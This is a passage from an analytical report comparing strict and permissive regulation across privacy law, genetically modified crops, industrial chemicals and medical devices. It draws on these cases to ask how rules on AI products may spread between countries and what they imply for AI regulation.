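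Lancieri and colleagues then extend the game to many countries. Each country may keep its own rules and tolerate some evasion. Governments may agree on common rules, as they partly have for merger review. Companies may adopt one powerful government's strict rule everywhere. Or the rules may diverge so far that companies have to build separate products or abandon some markets. Lancieri and colleagues expected AI to move towards the last outcome, with allies cooperating on selected issues, because governments treat AI as a matter of economic and national security. Their summary doesn't quantify the payoffs, so the forecast rests more on their reading of politics than on the game.

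### When should a strict rule spread?

Anu Bradford gave the name "Brussels effect" to the tendency of companies to apply a strict EU rule worldwide because separate versions cost more. Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), lists her five conditions:

- The EU market is large enough that companies want to stay in it.
- The EU has the expertise and power to write rules and enforce them.
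- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The thing it regulates can't easily move away. Consumers rarely emigrate to avoid a product rule, whereas investors can move their money.
- Companies can't cheaply divide their products or conduct between markets.

A company has a reason to obey a European rule in Europe because the market is large, the regulator is capable and the customers won't move elsewhere, but it has a reason to obey the same rule in Texas only if it is hard to sell a different version of the product in each place.

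In Siegmann and Anderljung's analysis, a company sells its EU version everywhere when that is more profitable than selling a separate version outside Europe. With a single version, it may lose some customers outside Europe, and it pays any compliance costs that grow with each additional user. With two, it pays to build, document and maintain the second version, and has to work out which customers should get which.

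Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chatbot's strict version, built for the precautionary country, annoys users in the permissive country with warnings. This cuts profit there by 10%, or 2.4 over 24 months, and extra staff to check its answers cost another 1. Selling the strict version in both countries therefore costs 3.4. The developer will sell two versions if it can create a looser one by changing a setting for 1, but will sell only the strict version if it would have to train a second model for 8.

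Liability can make it worthwhile for a developer to use the strict version everywhere. If that version is safer and lowers p in the permissive country from 0.10 to 0.05, it saves the developer 3 in expected losses there. The net cost of using it everywhere drops to 0.4, so even a second version that costs only 1 is no longer worth having. A strict rule should therefore spread more easily to countries where courts make companies pay for harm, and less easily when it adds paperwork but no safety.

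Much depends on how early in development the two versions have to split, or "fork" in Siegmann and Anderljung's term. A rule about training data may force an early fork, because the developer has to collect different data and retrain the model. A rule that chatbots must identify themselves allows a late fork, because the developer can add a line of text for users with European internet addresses. Similarly, an AI company that runs the model on its own servers can cheaply withhold a whole feature from one region.

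Lancieri and colleagues cite Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers as a recent example of the Brussels effect. Keeping a different port outside Europe would have meant making two kinds of hardware. Most AI products are much easier to vary by region. Large general models are a partial exception, because training a separate one for Europe would be very expensive, but a developer can still put different filters, features and terms of service around the same model.

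Before the EU passed the AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of it to spread beyond Europe. They thought the most likely parts included rules for medical devices and some software for managing workers, and requirements for risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity. Risk assessment seems a good candidate for general models, since a developer that has tested a model for Europe already has the results when it sells the same model elsewhere. Medical devices are less certain, because some makers of radiology software already sell different versions in different countries, and Siegmann and Anderljung note that companies with separate versions tend to keep them. A developer that launches first in a permissive country may also end up with separate versions when it reaches Europe, because its looser version already exists.

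### What the evidence shows so far

The best evidence comes from privacy law, where people had expected a strong Brussels effect. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, Google and Facebook announced changes that applied to users worldwide. To test whether other companies did the same, Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019. Many American services changed their policies, but only a small minority gave all users terms that met the European standard. Most services that brought their policies into line with the GDPR limited at least some of the new protections to Europeans.

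Frankenreiter also doubts that the cost of separate versions explains why some companies applied strict rules worldwide. Some of them may have wanted good publicity or a reputation for protecting privacy. If so, strict rules should spread mainly among well-known brands and in features that customers notice, and a hidden safety check would be unlikely to spread this way.

Privacy policies record what companies promise, which may differ from what their websites do. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2020) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that they reduced their connections to outside technology providers after the GDPR took effect. Sites aimed at people outside the EU did so too, although the law didn't bind them, which is evidence that its effects spread to some extent beyond the EU. This result may differ from Frankenreiter's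 because a lawyer can easily add a paragraph for Europeans only, whereas a programmer who deletes a tracker from a page usually deletes it for everyone.

By 2025 many large sites treated visitors differently by country. In January 2025, Yu and colleagues visited the same globally popular sites from ten countries and found about half as many tracker connections from Germany and Spain as from the eight countries outside the EU. Of the 420 sites whose cookie banners they could compare, 119 showed a banner in all ten countries, 97 showed none anywhere, and 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain. They call the 119 sites (28%) a moderate Brussels effect, but conclude that EU law acts mostly as a "Brussels shield" that protects people inside the EU.

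Even 28% may be too high, because several of the other countries have consent laws of their own. A site might show a banner in Brazil, for example, because Brazilian law requires it. Yu and colleagues found that almost a quarter of visits triggered a request to a location service run by OneTrust, a company that sells consent software. Websites can buy tools like this to tell Europeans from everyone else, so the cost of separate versions may have fallen since 2018. Where the Brussels effect depends on that cost, it can fade as the tools improve.

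There is much less evidence for AI. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, judged it too early to measure the AI Act's influence abroad, but predicted that this influence would be weaker than the GDPR's. One of Crum's reasons is that the risks of AI are less well understood than those of data collection, so governments are likely to try different rules and copy what works. Another is that AI companies need regulation to make customers trust them. The second reason could equally favour a Brussels effect, since a company might advertise in other countries that it complies with EU rules.

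ChatGPT Health looks more like a shield than a Brussels effect, because OpenAI kept it out of Europe and launched it in America without waiting to meet European rules. But this is only one product, and the exclusion affected where it was available rather than how it was designed. Even if a developer released the same model in Europe and America at the same time, that wouldn't prove a Brussels effect. The developer might have raised its standards everywhere to satisfy the EU, or the EU might have required only what the developer was already doing. To tell which happened, researchers would need to know what the developer changed because of the law and whether it made the same change for users elsewhere. They can't yet run that test on the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, because the EU has postponed them.

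## What happened with genetically modified crops and industrial chemicals?

It will be years before anyone can measure the effects of the AI Act's postponed duties, but genetically modified crops and industrial chemicals offer a much longer record. American farmers have grown modified crops since the mid-1990s, while European farmers have grown almost none. Since 2007, the EU has demanded safety data on thousands of chemicals that American law left alone for decades.

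### Regulating the plant or the technique

Most genetically modified (GM) crops are insect-resistant, herbicide-tolerant, or both. Insect-resistant Bt crops make a protein, taken from a soil bacterium, that kills certain insects. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller such as glyphosate, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds.

In 1986 the White House told federal agencies to regulate genetically modified (GM) products under existing laws. IRGC's *Transatlantic Patterns of Risk Regulation* (2017), a study from a risk research centre in Lausanne, notes that the United States has no federal law on genetic modification as a technique. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided to presume that food from GM plants was safe unless it differed significantly from other food. The Department of Agriculture checks whether a new plant could become a pest, and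 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews the insect-killing protein in a Bt crop much as it would review a pesticide. Developers of Bt maize therefore needed official clearance, but the agencies asked them ordinary questions about pests and pesticides.

The EU based its regulation on the technique used to alter an organism. A 1990 directive required a risk assessment and an authorisation for any organism whose genes had been altered in a way that doesn't occur naturally. Under the current rules, the European Food Safety Authority assesses the plant, national governments vote on whether to authorise it, and the European Commission decides if they can't agree.

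A breeder can make maize tolerate a given herbicide either by exposing seeds to a chemical that causes random mutations and keeping the survivors, or by inserting a gene. EU law exempts the first kind of plant from its GM rules because breeders have used random mutation for decades, but it requires a full dossier for the second. American officials in principle consider only what the plants do. In practice, the contrast with the EU is less clear, because the Department of Agriculture claimed authority over many GM crops because developers had used DNA from a plant-infecting bacterium to make them.

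Using existing laws doesn't guarantee speed. IRGC recounts that AquaBounty, which had engineered a fast-growing salmon, waited almost twenty years from its first submission of data until the FDA approved the fish in November 2015. The FDA had classed the salmon as a new animal drug, which by law needs approval before sale. It was quicker with genetically modified plants because it regulated them under a different statute. After the salmon's approval, Congress held up American sales until the FDA decided how to label it, and AquaBounty made its first sales in Canada instead.

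### Where farmers planted

Commercial planting of GM crops expanded rapidly from 1996, when farmers worldwide planted 1.7 million hectares, mostly in the United States. By 1999 the total was 39.9 million hectares, according to *Pocket K No. 16* (2020), a fact sheet that describes GM crops as the fastest-adopted crop technology in modern agriculture.

The EU approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops for several years after 1998. In June 1999 five governments, including France and Italy, declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. No law imposed the halt, which lasted until the Commission authorised imports of a GM sweetcorn in May 2004. Between 1998 and 2004, the area planted with GM crops worldwide nearly tripled, from 27.8 to 81 million hectares.

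The gap has never closed. The 2024 figures below come from AgbioInvestor's *Total GM Crop Areas Increased in 2024* (2025) for the United States and Brazil, Seed World's *Adoption Record* (2025) for Argentina, Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops* for Canada, and a monitoring report by France's food safety agency, Anses, for Spain and Portugal.

| Country | GM crops in 2024 (hectares) |
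|---|---|
| United States | 75,400,000 |
| Brazil | 67,900,000 |
| Argentina | 23,800,000 |
| Canada | 11,700,000 |
| Spain | 69,411 |
| Portugal | 906 |

No other EU country grew genetically modified crops. The US area planted with them was more than a thousand times the EU's. ISAAA (2026), an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, puts the US area at 79.9 million hectares, which differs from the other estimate by about 64 times the EU's total.

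Genetically modified crops covered a record 216 million hectares worldwide in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. Brazil's area rose to 70 million hectares, while the United States' area fell by 0.2%. Soya and maize account for 84% of the global area, according to the Japanese agriculture ministry's summary, *世界の遺伝子組換え農作物栽培状況（2025年）*.

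The United States and the EU fit the claim that regulatory tradition predicts where a product appears. Brazil fits badly, because its law, like the EU's, requires approval for GM crops as such, yet it became a huge market for them. A consumer group sued in 1998 and blocked the first herbicide-tolerant soya. Farmers in the south planted seed smuggled from Argentina anyway, and by 2003 they had planted so much that the government legalised the harvest. Two years later a new law strengthened an expert commission, which then approved dozens of crops. Brazil shows that a prior approval requirement need not keep a product out if the authority usually says yes, and that officials may end up approving what people are already doing.

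Spain and France have been subject to the same EU law, yet Spain has grown Bt maize every year since 1998 and France bans it. Pests explain much of Spain's interest. The corn borer, a moth whose larvae eat maize stalks, is endemic in the Ebro valley, which has about three-quarters of Spain's GM maize, according to *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (Guerrero, 2025), a report for the US Department of Agriculture. Farmers without corn borers have little reason to pay extra for the seed.

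Slow approvals also left Europe with an old product. Spain still grows MON810, a type of Bt maize approved in 1998 and the only GM crop EU farmers may plant. Guerrero calls it obsolete and expects no new Spanish GM crop to reach the market within five years. Companies and universities run few field trials in Spain because they see little chance of selling what they develop. Guerrero's employer has an interest in opening European markets, but the planting figures are consistent with this account. A precautionary system can therefore prevent a product from improving as well as delay its arrival.

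### The trade dispute

The United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. They challenged the general halt on approvals, the delays to particular products, and six European governments' bans on crops that the EU had already approved.

WTO rules on food safety and plant health let a government choose how much protection it wants, but require it to complete approval procedures without "undue delay" and base restrictions on a risk assessment. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU's halt on approvals had caused undue delay and that the national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. The EU's own scientific committees had already reviewed the banned crops and found no reason to prohibit them, which made the bans hard to defend.

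The panel didn't decide whether GM crops are safe, or whether the EU may require approval for them at all. A government could comply by deciding each application promptly, whether it approved or rejected the crop.

The EU did not appeal, and the ruling had little effect on what European farmers grew. The EU had already resumed approvals, almost all of them for imports rather than planting. In 2015 it let each government ban cultivation for reasons such as land use or farm policy, which require no evidence of danger. Only nine countries declined to use this power, according to Guerrero.

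Shops and food companies also influenced how Europe used GM crops. EU law requires a label on food with GM ingredients, and most Spanish manufacturers removed the ingredients to avoid the label. Meat from animals that ate GM feed needs no label, so European farmers import large quantities of GM soya. Europeans began using GM crops on a large scale soon after Americans did, but mainly as livestock feed.

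Strict importers can also hold back a launch in a permissive country. Monsanto sought approval for its herbicide-tolerant wheat in the United States and Canada but shelved it in 2004 because buyers in Europe and Japan threatened to buy their wheat elsewhere. Argentina approved a drought-tolerant wheat in 2020 on condition that Brazil, its main customer, accepted it too. As with the Brussels effect, the problem was the cost of keeping separate versions, because grain from different farms mixes in trucks and silos.

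The mixing also led to the largest legal costs. In 2006 traces of an experimental herbicide-tolerant rice turned up in the American harvest. European and Japanese buyers cut back their purchases, prices fell, and in 2011 the developer, Bayer, agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million. Nobody had shown that the rice made anyone ill. American liability law made Bayer pay for losses that farmers suffered largely because foreign regulators were strict.

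### China held back its own research

Chinese farmers were growing a virus-resistant GM tobacco in the early 1990s, before American farmers planted any GM crop on a commercial scale. In 1997 China approved Bt cotton, which spread quickly because bollworms had become resistant to the usual insecticides. In 2008 the government launched a roughly $3.5 billion research programme on GM crops and animals.

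China was more cautious with food crops. In 2009 the Ministry of Agriculture gave safety certificates to two kinds of Bt rice and one modified maize, but the seed also needed a variety registration before it could be sold, and the authorities did not grant one. The ministry renewed the certificates after they expired in 2014, but companies still could not sell the rice. By then Xi Jinping had told officials to be bold in research but cautious in bringing GM crops to market, and not to let foreign companies dominate that market. Many Chinese consumers also distrusted GM food, and a 2012 scandal over a trial that had fed modified rice to schoolchildren increased their distrust.

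Official control was also incomplete. From 2006, European border inspectors found unauthorised Chinese Bt rice in imported noodles and other products, so some farmers must have been growing it.

After decades of caution, China's government then approved a series of GM maize and soya seeds. Malaya (2025) reported that analysts expected the area under GM maize to grow from about 10 million mu (0.67 million hectares) in 2024 to between 40 and 50 million mu (2.7 to 3.3 million hectares) in 2025. China's total GM area rose 79% that year, according to AgriBusiness Global. Even so, GM seed covered only about 7% of China's maize land, compared with over 90% in the United States and Brazil, according to Tridge's *China’s GM-corn trial yields mixed results*.

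Food security seems to have driven the change. China imports more maize and soya than any other country, and growing more at home would make it less dependent on American farmers during a trade war. This suggests that in a state-directed system, long waits and sudden expansions follow political priorities. It also suggests that state direction alone is little help in predicting whether a product will arrive early or late, and that a large research budget is a poor sign of an early launch.

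### Was Europe any safer?

Americans have eaten GM food since the mid-1990s and Western Europeans have eaten much less of it, so comparing them provides a rough natural experiment. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences compared long-term trends in cancer, obesity, kidney disease, coeliac disease, food allergies and autism in North America and Western Europe, and found no differences that it could link to GM food. It also found no substantiated evidence in animal feeding studies and chemical analyses that food from GM crops was less safe than other food. A European Commission review of 130 EU-funded projects had concluded in 2010 that biotechnology was not in itself riskier than conventional breeding.

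The comparison between continents can detect only large effects. Americans and Europeans differ in diet, medical care and much else, which could easily hide a small rise in a common disease. But the feeding studies also suggest that the crops are safe, and a serious danger would probably have shown up somewhere by now.

The known scares fit this pattern. In 2000, American taco shells turned out to contain StarLink, a Bt maize that the EPA had approved only for animals because it might cause allergies. Manufacturers recalled hundreds of products. Government scientists tested blood from people who reported reactions and found no sign of an allergy to the StarLink protein. A few years earlier, the seed company Pioneer had created a real hazard by putting a Brazil nut gene into soya to make better animal feed. Even under the permissive system, the company had the soya tested on blood from people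 with nut allergies, and dropped it when the results showed that it would probably have made them ill.

The environmental record is more mixed. IRGC cites the National Academies' finding that Bt crops reduced insecticide spraying while herbicide-tolerant crops increased herbicide use. Klümper and Qaim's 2014 analysis of 147 studies found that GM crops cut pesticide use by 37% and raised yields by 22% on average, with larger gains in poor countries. But American farmers relied so heavily on glyphosate that many weeds evolved resistance to it. European farmers mostly avoided that problem but gave up most of the savings on insecticide.

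The stricter side was therefore not measurably safer on health. This is weaker evidence against precaution than it seems, because screening can only prevent harm if some of the products are dangerous, and approved GM crops apparently weren't. Officials in 1998 didn't know that, but their caution still had drawbacks, which grew as evidence of safety accumulated and the rules stayed in place.

### Gene editing moves the EU closer to America

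Gene editing lets a breeder change a plant's DNA at a chosen spot, often without adding DNA from another species. The result can be identical to a plant that arose by chance. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the 2001 GM law, which the European Commission acknowledges predates the new techniques. Breeders therefore needed authorisation for a mutation made by gene editing, but not for the same mutation made by bombarding seeds with radiation.

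The EU adopted new rules on 17 June 2026 that sort edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have occurred naturally or come from conventional breeding. Developers must have this status verified but don't need a GM authorisation. Organic farmers still may not use these plants, according to Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), a British government summary. All other edited plants fall into category 2 and stay under an adapted version of the GM law. They need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a label. National governments can still ban their cultivation, according to Food Safety Magazine.

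The rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, the old law covers every gene-edited plant. The Commission still has to write the detailed requirements for verification, and it collected comments on them in September.

The law firm Osborne Clarke describes the change as a move to judging edited plants by their final genetic make-up instead of how they were made. American officials have claimed to apply a similar test since 1986. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) reports that developers outside the EU are already selling or finishing low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize.

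Opponents of the EU's new GMO rules have gone to court. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, announced a challenge on 2 September 2026, citing health concerns, as Týden.cz's *Fico* (2026) reported. A German association of organic breeders has also sued, according to *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* on the campaign site GMWatch. Slovakia was one of the nine countries that chose not to opt out of GM crops in 2015, so a government's position on a technology can reverse within about ten years.

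The four nations of the United Kingdom share a central government and much of their history, but they have reached three different positions on "precision bred" plants. England passed its own law on them in 2023, which took effect for plants in 2025. Companies may sell the resulting products in Scotland and Wales, but farmers there may not grow the plants. Defra notes that Northern Ireland currently allows neither.

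### Chemicals that were already on sale

The American law on industrial chemicals, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, was initially more ambitious than the EU's 1979 law. Vogel notes that TSCA covered both new and existing substances, whereas the EU's law set up approval procedures only for new ones.

TSCA treated chemicals already in use very differently from new ones. About 62,000 chemicals were in use when the EPA drew up its first inventory, and all of them could stay on sale without new tests. The EPA could order a company to test one, but normally it first had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which is hard to do without test results. To ban a chemical, the EPA also had to show that it had chosen the least burdensome way to control the risk.

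The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos shows how hard it was to restrict a chemical under US law. The agency spent ten years building its case against a material known to cause cancer, and announced a ban on most uses in 1989. Two years later, a federal court threw out most of the ban because the EPA had not properly weighed the alternatives and their costs.

A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical. It had to hand over any safety data it had, but it didn't have to generate any. In a 2005 review, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported the EPA's estimate that only about 15% of these notices included health or safety test data. When data were missing, EPA scientists compared the new chemical with similar ones whose effects they knew.

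Exempting old products from testing can make the market more dangerous. Suppose a company invents a safer degreaser that would earn €60,000 a year, and the tests required of new chemicals cost €300,000. The company would need five years to recover that, while the maker of the old, more toxic degreaser pays nothing. It may well decide to drop the safer product. The problem was even worse in Europe, which required tests of new chemicals sold in amounts as small as ten kilograms a year but left about 100,000 older ones largely untested.

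### REACH and the American reform

The EU replaced its system in 2007 with a regulation called REACH, whose slogan is "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year has to register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply information on its hazards. Larger amounts require more tests. REACH treats old and new substances alike, although companies had until 2010, 2013 or 2018 to register most of the old ones, with the largest volumes first. By the last deadline, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances.

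Registration isn't approval, because the agency first checks only whether a file is complete, and a company can normally start selling three weeks after submitting it. The agency later examines only some files in depth, and it has often found important data missing from them. For the riskiest substances, REACH also requires special authorisation or imposes an outright restriction.

In the previous section's launch formula, REACH has a high compliance cost (C) but a short official wait (d), not counting the time the tests take. The old TSCA had a low C and a 90-day wait. A company couldn't have inferred these differences in cost and wait from the label "precautionary".

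Congress amended TSCA in 2016. The EPA now has to decide whether a new chemical is likely to pose an unreasonable risk before a company may make it, so a company can no longer go ahead just because the agency hasn't responded. The EPA can also order tests more easily, has to review existing chemicals on a schedule, and no longer has to prove that it chose the least burdensome rule. Since the amendment, it has usually missed its 90-day deadline for new chemicals. A product with its data ready may therefore reach the market sooner in Europe, despite Europe's reputation for stricter regulation.

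### New substances and hazards caught

America recorded more new chemicals than the EU. About 20,000 joined the American inventory between 1979 and 2005, or roughly 770 a year. In a 2001 policy paper, the European Commission counted some 2,700 new substances in the EU since 1981, or roughly 135 a year. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the American number includes many polymers (the long molecules in plastics), which European rules mostly left out. The lists also don't show whether a substance had already gone on sale elsewhere, so they are consistent with companies launching first in America but don't prove it.

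The effect of REACH on innovation is harder to judge. Surveys for the Commission found that some companies moved research staff to compliance work, and that some got ideas for new products from the data they had to collect. REACH also raised the threshold for testing new substances from ten kilograms to a tonne, and it lets companies apply for a five-year exemption for substances they use in product research. For small inventors, it may have been less of a burden than the old European law.

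By 2005, the US EPA had acted to reduce the risks of about 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals it had reviewed, or one in nine, according to the GAO. Of the 62,000 old chemicals, it had required testing for fewer than 200 and restricted five. New chemicals are very unlikely to have been a thousand times more dangerous than old ones. The difference arose mostly because the law required the EPA to review new chemicals but not old ones.

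Since the 2016 reform, the EPA has reviewed more of the older chemicals. By the end of 2024 it had restricted five substances after full risk evaluations, including asbestos and the solvent trichloroethylene, and five others under a faster procedure. The EU's list of "substances of very high concern" has about 250 entries, but listing mainly obliges companies to tell customers about the substance, so it isn't equivalent to an American ban. IRGC concludes that the US and the EU both still lack data and give companies too little reason to replace hazardous chemicals.

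A fairer test would put the same chemicals through both systems, as the EPA and the European Commission did in the early 1990s. For more than a hundred substances, they compared the EPA's predictions from molecular structure with the test results that European law required. The predictions were good for some effects, such as toxicity to fish, and weaker for others. The agencies concluded that the American method was useful for screening but would improve if the EPA asked for selected tests. Requiring data catches things that expert predictions miss, though the predictions were better than critics of TSCA might expect.

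Political will could also make up for a weak law. In the late 1970s the EPA used TSCA to ban most aerosol sprays containing CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer. The ban affected household products worth nearly $3 billion, and almost the whole American aerosol market switched within three years. The EU, which later wrote REACH, moved more slowly. Vogel recounts that it at first refused to act and then agreed to a 30% cut, which industry could achieve without much difficulty.

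It is difficult to say whether Americans or Europeans ended up healthier, but their exposure is easier to compare. In a 2004 review, the chemist Ronald Hites found about 35 nanograms of certain flame retardants per gram of body fat in Americans and about 2 in Europeans. Weak American chemical law was part of the reason, but so was a strict Californian fire standard that led furniture makers to add these chemicals to their foam. A rule meant to reduce fire risk therefore increased chemical exposure, which a study of chemical law alone would have missed.

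Liability was a poor substitute for testing when harm was slow to appear. American companies began making PFAS, a family of extremely persistent chemicals used in non-stick pans and firefighting foam, around the middle of the twentieth century. In 2023, 3M agreed to its largest settlement, at least $10.3 billion to clean drinking water. Most of the managers who had decided to sell the chemicals had left their jobs long before. Europe was affected too, and five European governments did not propose restricting the whole family until 2023.

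### What carries over to AI

Crops depend on local conditions in a way that software doesn't. Bt maize is worth buying only where the pests it kills are present, and a variety bred for Iowa may do badly in Aragon. A company can launch a chatbot in both places at the same time, and someone in a country where it is unavailable may still reach it through a foreign account. Governments can therefore keep out a seed more easily than a model. Companies can also give each country a different version of a chatbot more easily than they can keep two kinds of grain apart, so a strict importer has less power over an AI launch abroad than Europe and Japan had over Monsanto's genetically modified wheat.

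Chemicals such as PFAS stay in soil and blood after sales stop. The developer of the skin chatbot could switch it off in a day, which makes a permissive launch less risky, provided someone notices the harm. Models that people have downloaded are more like PFAS, because they can stay in use after the developer withdraws them. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo what people have already done with it, such as stealing medical records.

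Chemical testing rules are harder to apply to AI because models are replaced so quickly. A company can spread the cost of REACH tests over decades of selling the same molecule, but an AI developer would have little time to recover such costs. Spain's outdated maize suggests that if new versions needed approval and old ones didn't, users could be left with an approved but inferior model, possibly one with known security flaws.

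The AI Act, like TSCA, exempts old products. Its duties for high-risk systems generally won't apply to a system on the market before the deadline unless the developer significantly changes its design, although public authorities get only a limited grace period. The exemption could give a hospital supplier a reason to keep selling an old diagnostic program instead of a safer redesign. TSCA's 62,000 untested chemicals show how long such a gap can last if nobody sets a date for closing it.

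Europe's experience with gene editing is a warning about rules that depend on technique. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, and California's frontier law uses a threshold of 10^26. These thresholds depend on how a developer made the model, much as Europe's GM law depends on how a breeder made the plant. They are easy to check, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so the thresholds could eventually miss a dangerous model and catch a harmless one. The Commission can change the European threshold without a new law, whereas plant breeders needed one and will have waited ten years from the 2018 ruling by the time it applies.

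## Were medical devices less safe when they were launched first under lighter rules?

Europe regulated genetically modified crops more strictly than the United States did, but for almost thirty years it was more lenient on high-risk medical implants. Manufacturers often sold new implants in Europe long before American patients could get them, if they ever could. If lighter rules make products less safe, devices launched first in Europe should have had more safety problems than those launched first in the United States.

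### Performing as intended and helping the patient

Under the EU's Medical Devices Directive of 1993, a high-risk device needed a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements and may be sold throughout the EU. Notified bodies, the private organisations that also appear in the AI Act, decided whether a device qualified by checking that it was safe and performed as its maker intended. Manufacturers could choose among more than 70 of these bodies, according to *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020), an economic study of heart stents. In the United States, the FDA also asked for evidence that a high-risk device was effective, meaning that it benefited patients.

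A stent is a small mesh tube that holds a narrowed heart artery open. It performs as intended if it opens the artery and stays in place. To show that it is effective, the manufacturer has to compare the number of deaths, heart attacks and repeat procedures among patients who have it and patients who have another stent. Such trials generally involve thousands of patients and cost tens of millions of dollars. The two standards overlap, though. Grennan and Town point out that if 10% of patients need a repeat procedure instead of 5%, the problem could be one of safety, effectiveness or both.

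The two systems differ more because of their history than because of a general European or American attitude to risk. Congress gave the FDA power over devices in 1976, after a contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield injured several thousand women. The EU wrote its directive after a long and frustrating attempt to harmonise national rules on food and drugs, and wanted to avoid another detailed system of government approvals. It took the same approach to toys and pressure vessels.

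American law also has a lighter route to market, 510(k), which most devices take. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, usually without clinical data (Damkjær, Elkjær and colleagues, *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*, 2025). Only the riskiest new devices need full premarket approval.

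For devices sold on both sides of the Atlantic, TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* gives a median gap between EU and US approval of one month on the 510(k) route and 36.3 months on the premarket route. The premarket gap adds about three years to d, the American waiting time in the launch formula. OrthoBuzz (2016) reports an exception for orthopaedic devices, which the FDA approved faster than the EU did. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, examined 27 heart devices that had recently received CE marks and found that only seven also had FDA approval, which had come three to seven years later.

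### More alerts after European launches

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received CE marks between 2005 and 2010. They searched public databases for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

| First approval | Devices | Devices with a safety alert or recall |
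|---|---|---|
| EU | 232 | 62 (27%) |
| United States | 77 | 11 (14%) |

They then adjusted for time, medical field, regulatory pathway and company size, and got a hazard ratio of 2.9 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). At any given time after approval, a device with no alert or recall so far was almost three times as likely to have its first one if the EU had approved it first. NeuroNews' *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA* reports that the rate was 4.6 times as high for recalls alone.

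The interval is wide because few of the devices launched first in America had problems. If two more of them had had an alert, the raw difference between 27% and 14% would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But adjusting for the characteristics that Hwang and colleagues measured widened the gap, so those characteristics don't explain it.

### Did the rules cause the difference?

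Companies may have sent their riskier devices to Europe first. The FDA demanded long trials for the devices most likely to injure someone, so companies had the most to gain from launching those in Europe. Such devices often go wrong under strict approval too. Damkjær and colleagues cite a finding that 27% of the high-risk devices given premarket approval by the FDA between 2008 and 2017 had been recalled by the end of 2019. Hwang's figure for European launches is also 27%, though the match is partly coincidence because Hwang counted alerts as well as recalls. Still, the finding suggests that the 14% for American launches reflects a safer mix of products. Hwang and colleagues did adjust for regulatory pathway, but two devices on the same pathway can carry very different risks.

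Of the 232 devices in the European group, 103 had no American approval. Some of their makers probably never applied, and others would have failed. These devices should be included when estimating what would happen if America adopted the old European rules, because the FDA exists to keep bad devices out, but excluded when testing whether an identical device does more harm if it is launched first in Europe. The 27% figure includes them, while the adjusted model had a separate term for devices approved only in the EU.

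Europe's records were also much poorer than America's. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, describes a British study in which researchers asked the makers of 192 withdrawn or recalled devices for details such as the clinical data behind the approval. Only four makers supplied them. Manufacturers' safety notices in Britain rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, but devices are unlikely to have become twelve times as dangerous in that time. Unrecorded problems in Europe would make devices launched there look safer than they were, so the real gap may be larger than the one Hwang and colleagues found. However, not every safety alert involves an injury, and companies recall some devices for minor faults.

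Earlier comparisons came from organisations with an interest in the result. Boston Consulting Group, in work funded by the American device industry's lobby, found no difference in recalls between the EU and the US for devices sold in both. But that comparison leaves out the devices that the FDA kept off the American market. The FDA replied with a report on 12 devices, which it chose itself, that the EU had approved and the FDA had not. Four had seriously harmed patients, and the FDA judged that the other eight would have failed its test of effectiveness.

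A metal hip made by DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, shows why the regulatory pathway can matter more than the country. Many patients needed a second operation after metal debris damaged the tissue around the joint, and DePuy recalled the hip worldwide in 2010. American patients were protected from the version that caps the thigh bone because the FDA had never approved it, but they were exposed to the total hip replacement, which the FDA had cleared through the 510(k) pathway without a clinical trial.

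Europe's lighter rules probably let through more faulty devices, but a threefold effect seems too large because many of the riskiest products launched there first.

### What European doctors learned from American trials

Grennan and Town studied only stents, which avoids much of the problem of comparing unlike devices. They collected monthly data on stent use at 372 American and 416 European hospitals between 2004 and 2013. Over that period, manufacturers sold 109 different stents in the EU and 21 in the United States. Stents that reached America had gone on sale in Europe ten months earlier on average, or 17 months earlier if they had a drug coating.

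Europeans had more stents to choose from, but less published evidence about them. About 86% of the stents on sale in America had a published clinical trial before launch, compared with 20% in Europe. Among stents with published trials, the median number of patients was 1,313 for American launches and 280 for European ones.

Some of the stents on sale in Europe were also going through American trials and others weren't, which let Grennan and Town test whether the extra evidence mattered. Doctors seemed about equally unsure of both groups at first. Over the next two years, they used the stents in American trials more and more, and their use of each one became steadier as results came out. Neither change occurred with the other stents. Grennan and Town found no such pattern for artery-widening balloons, which faced similar rules on both continents.

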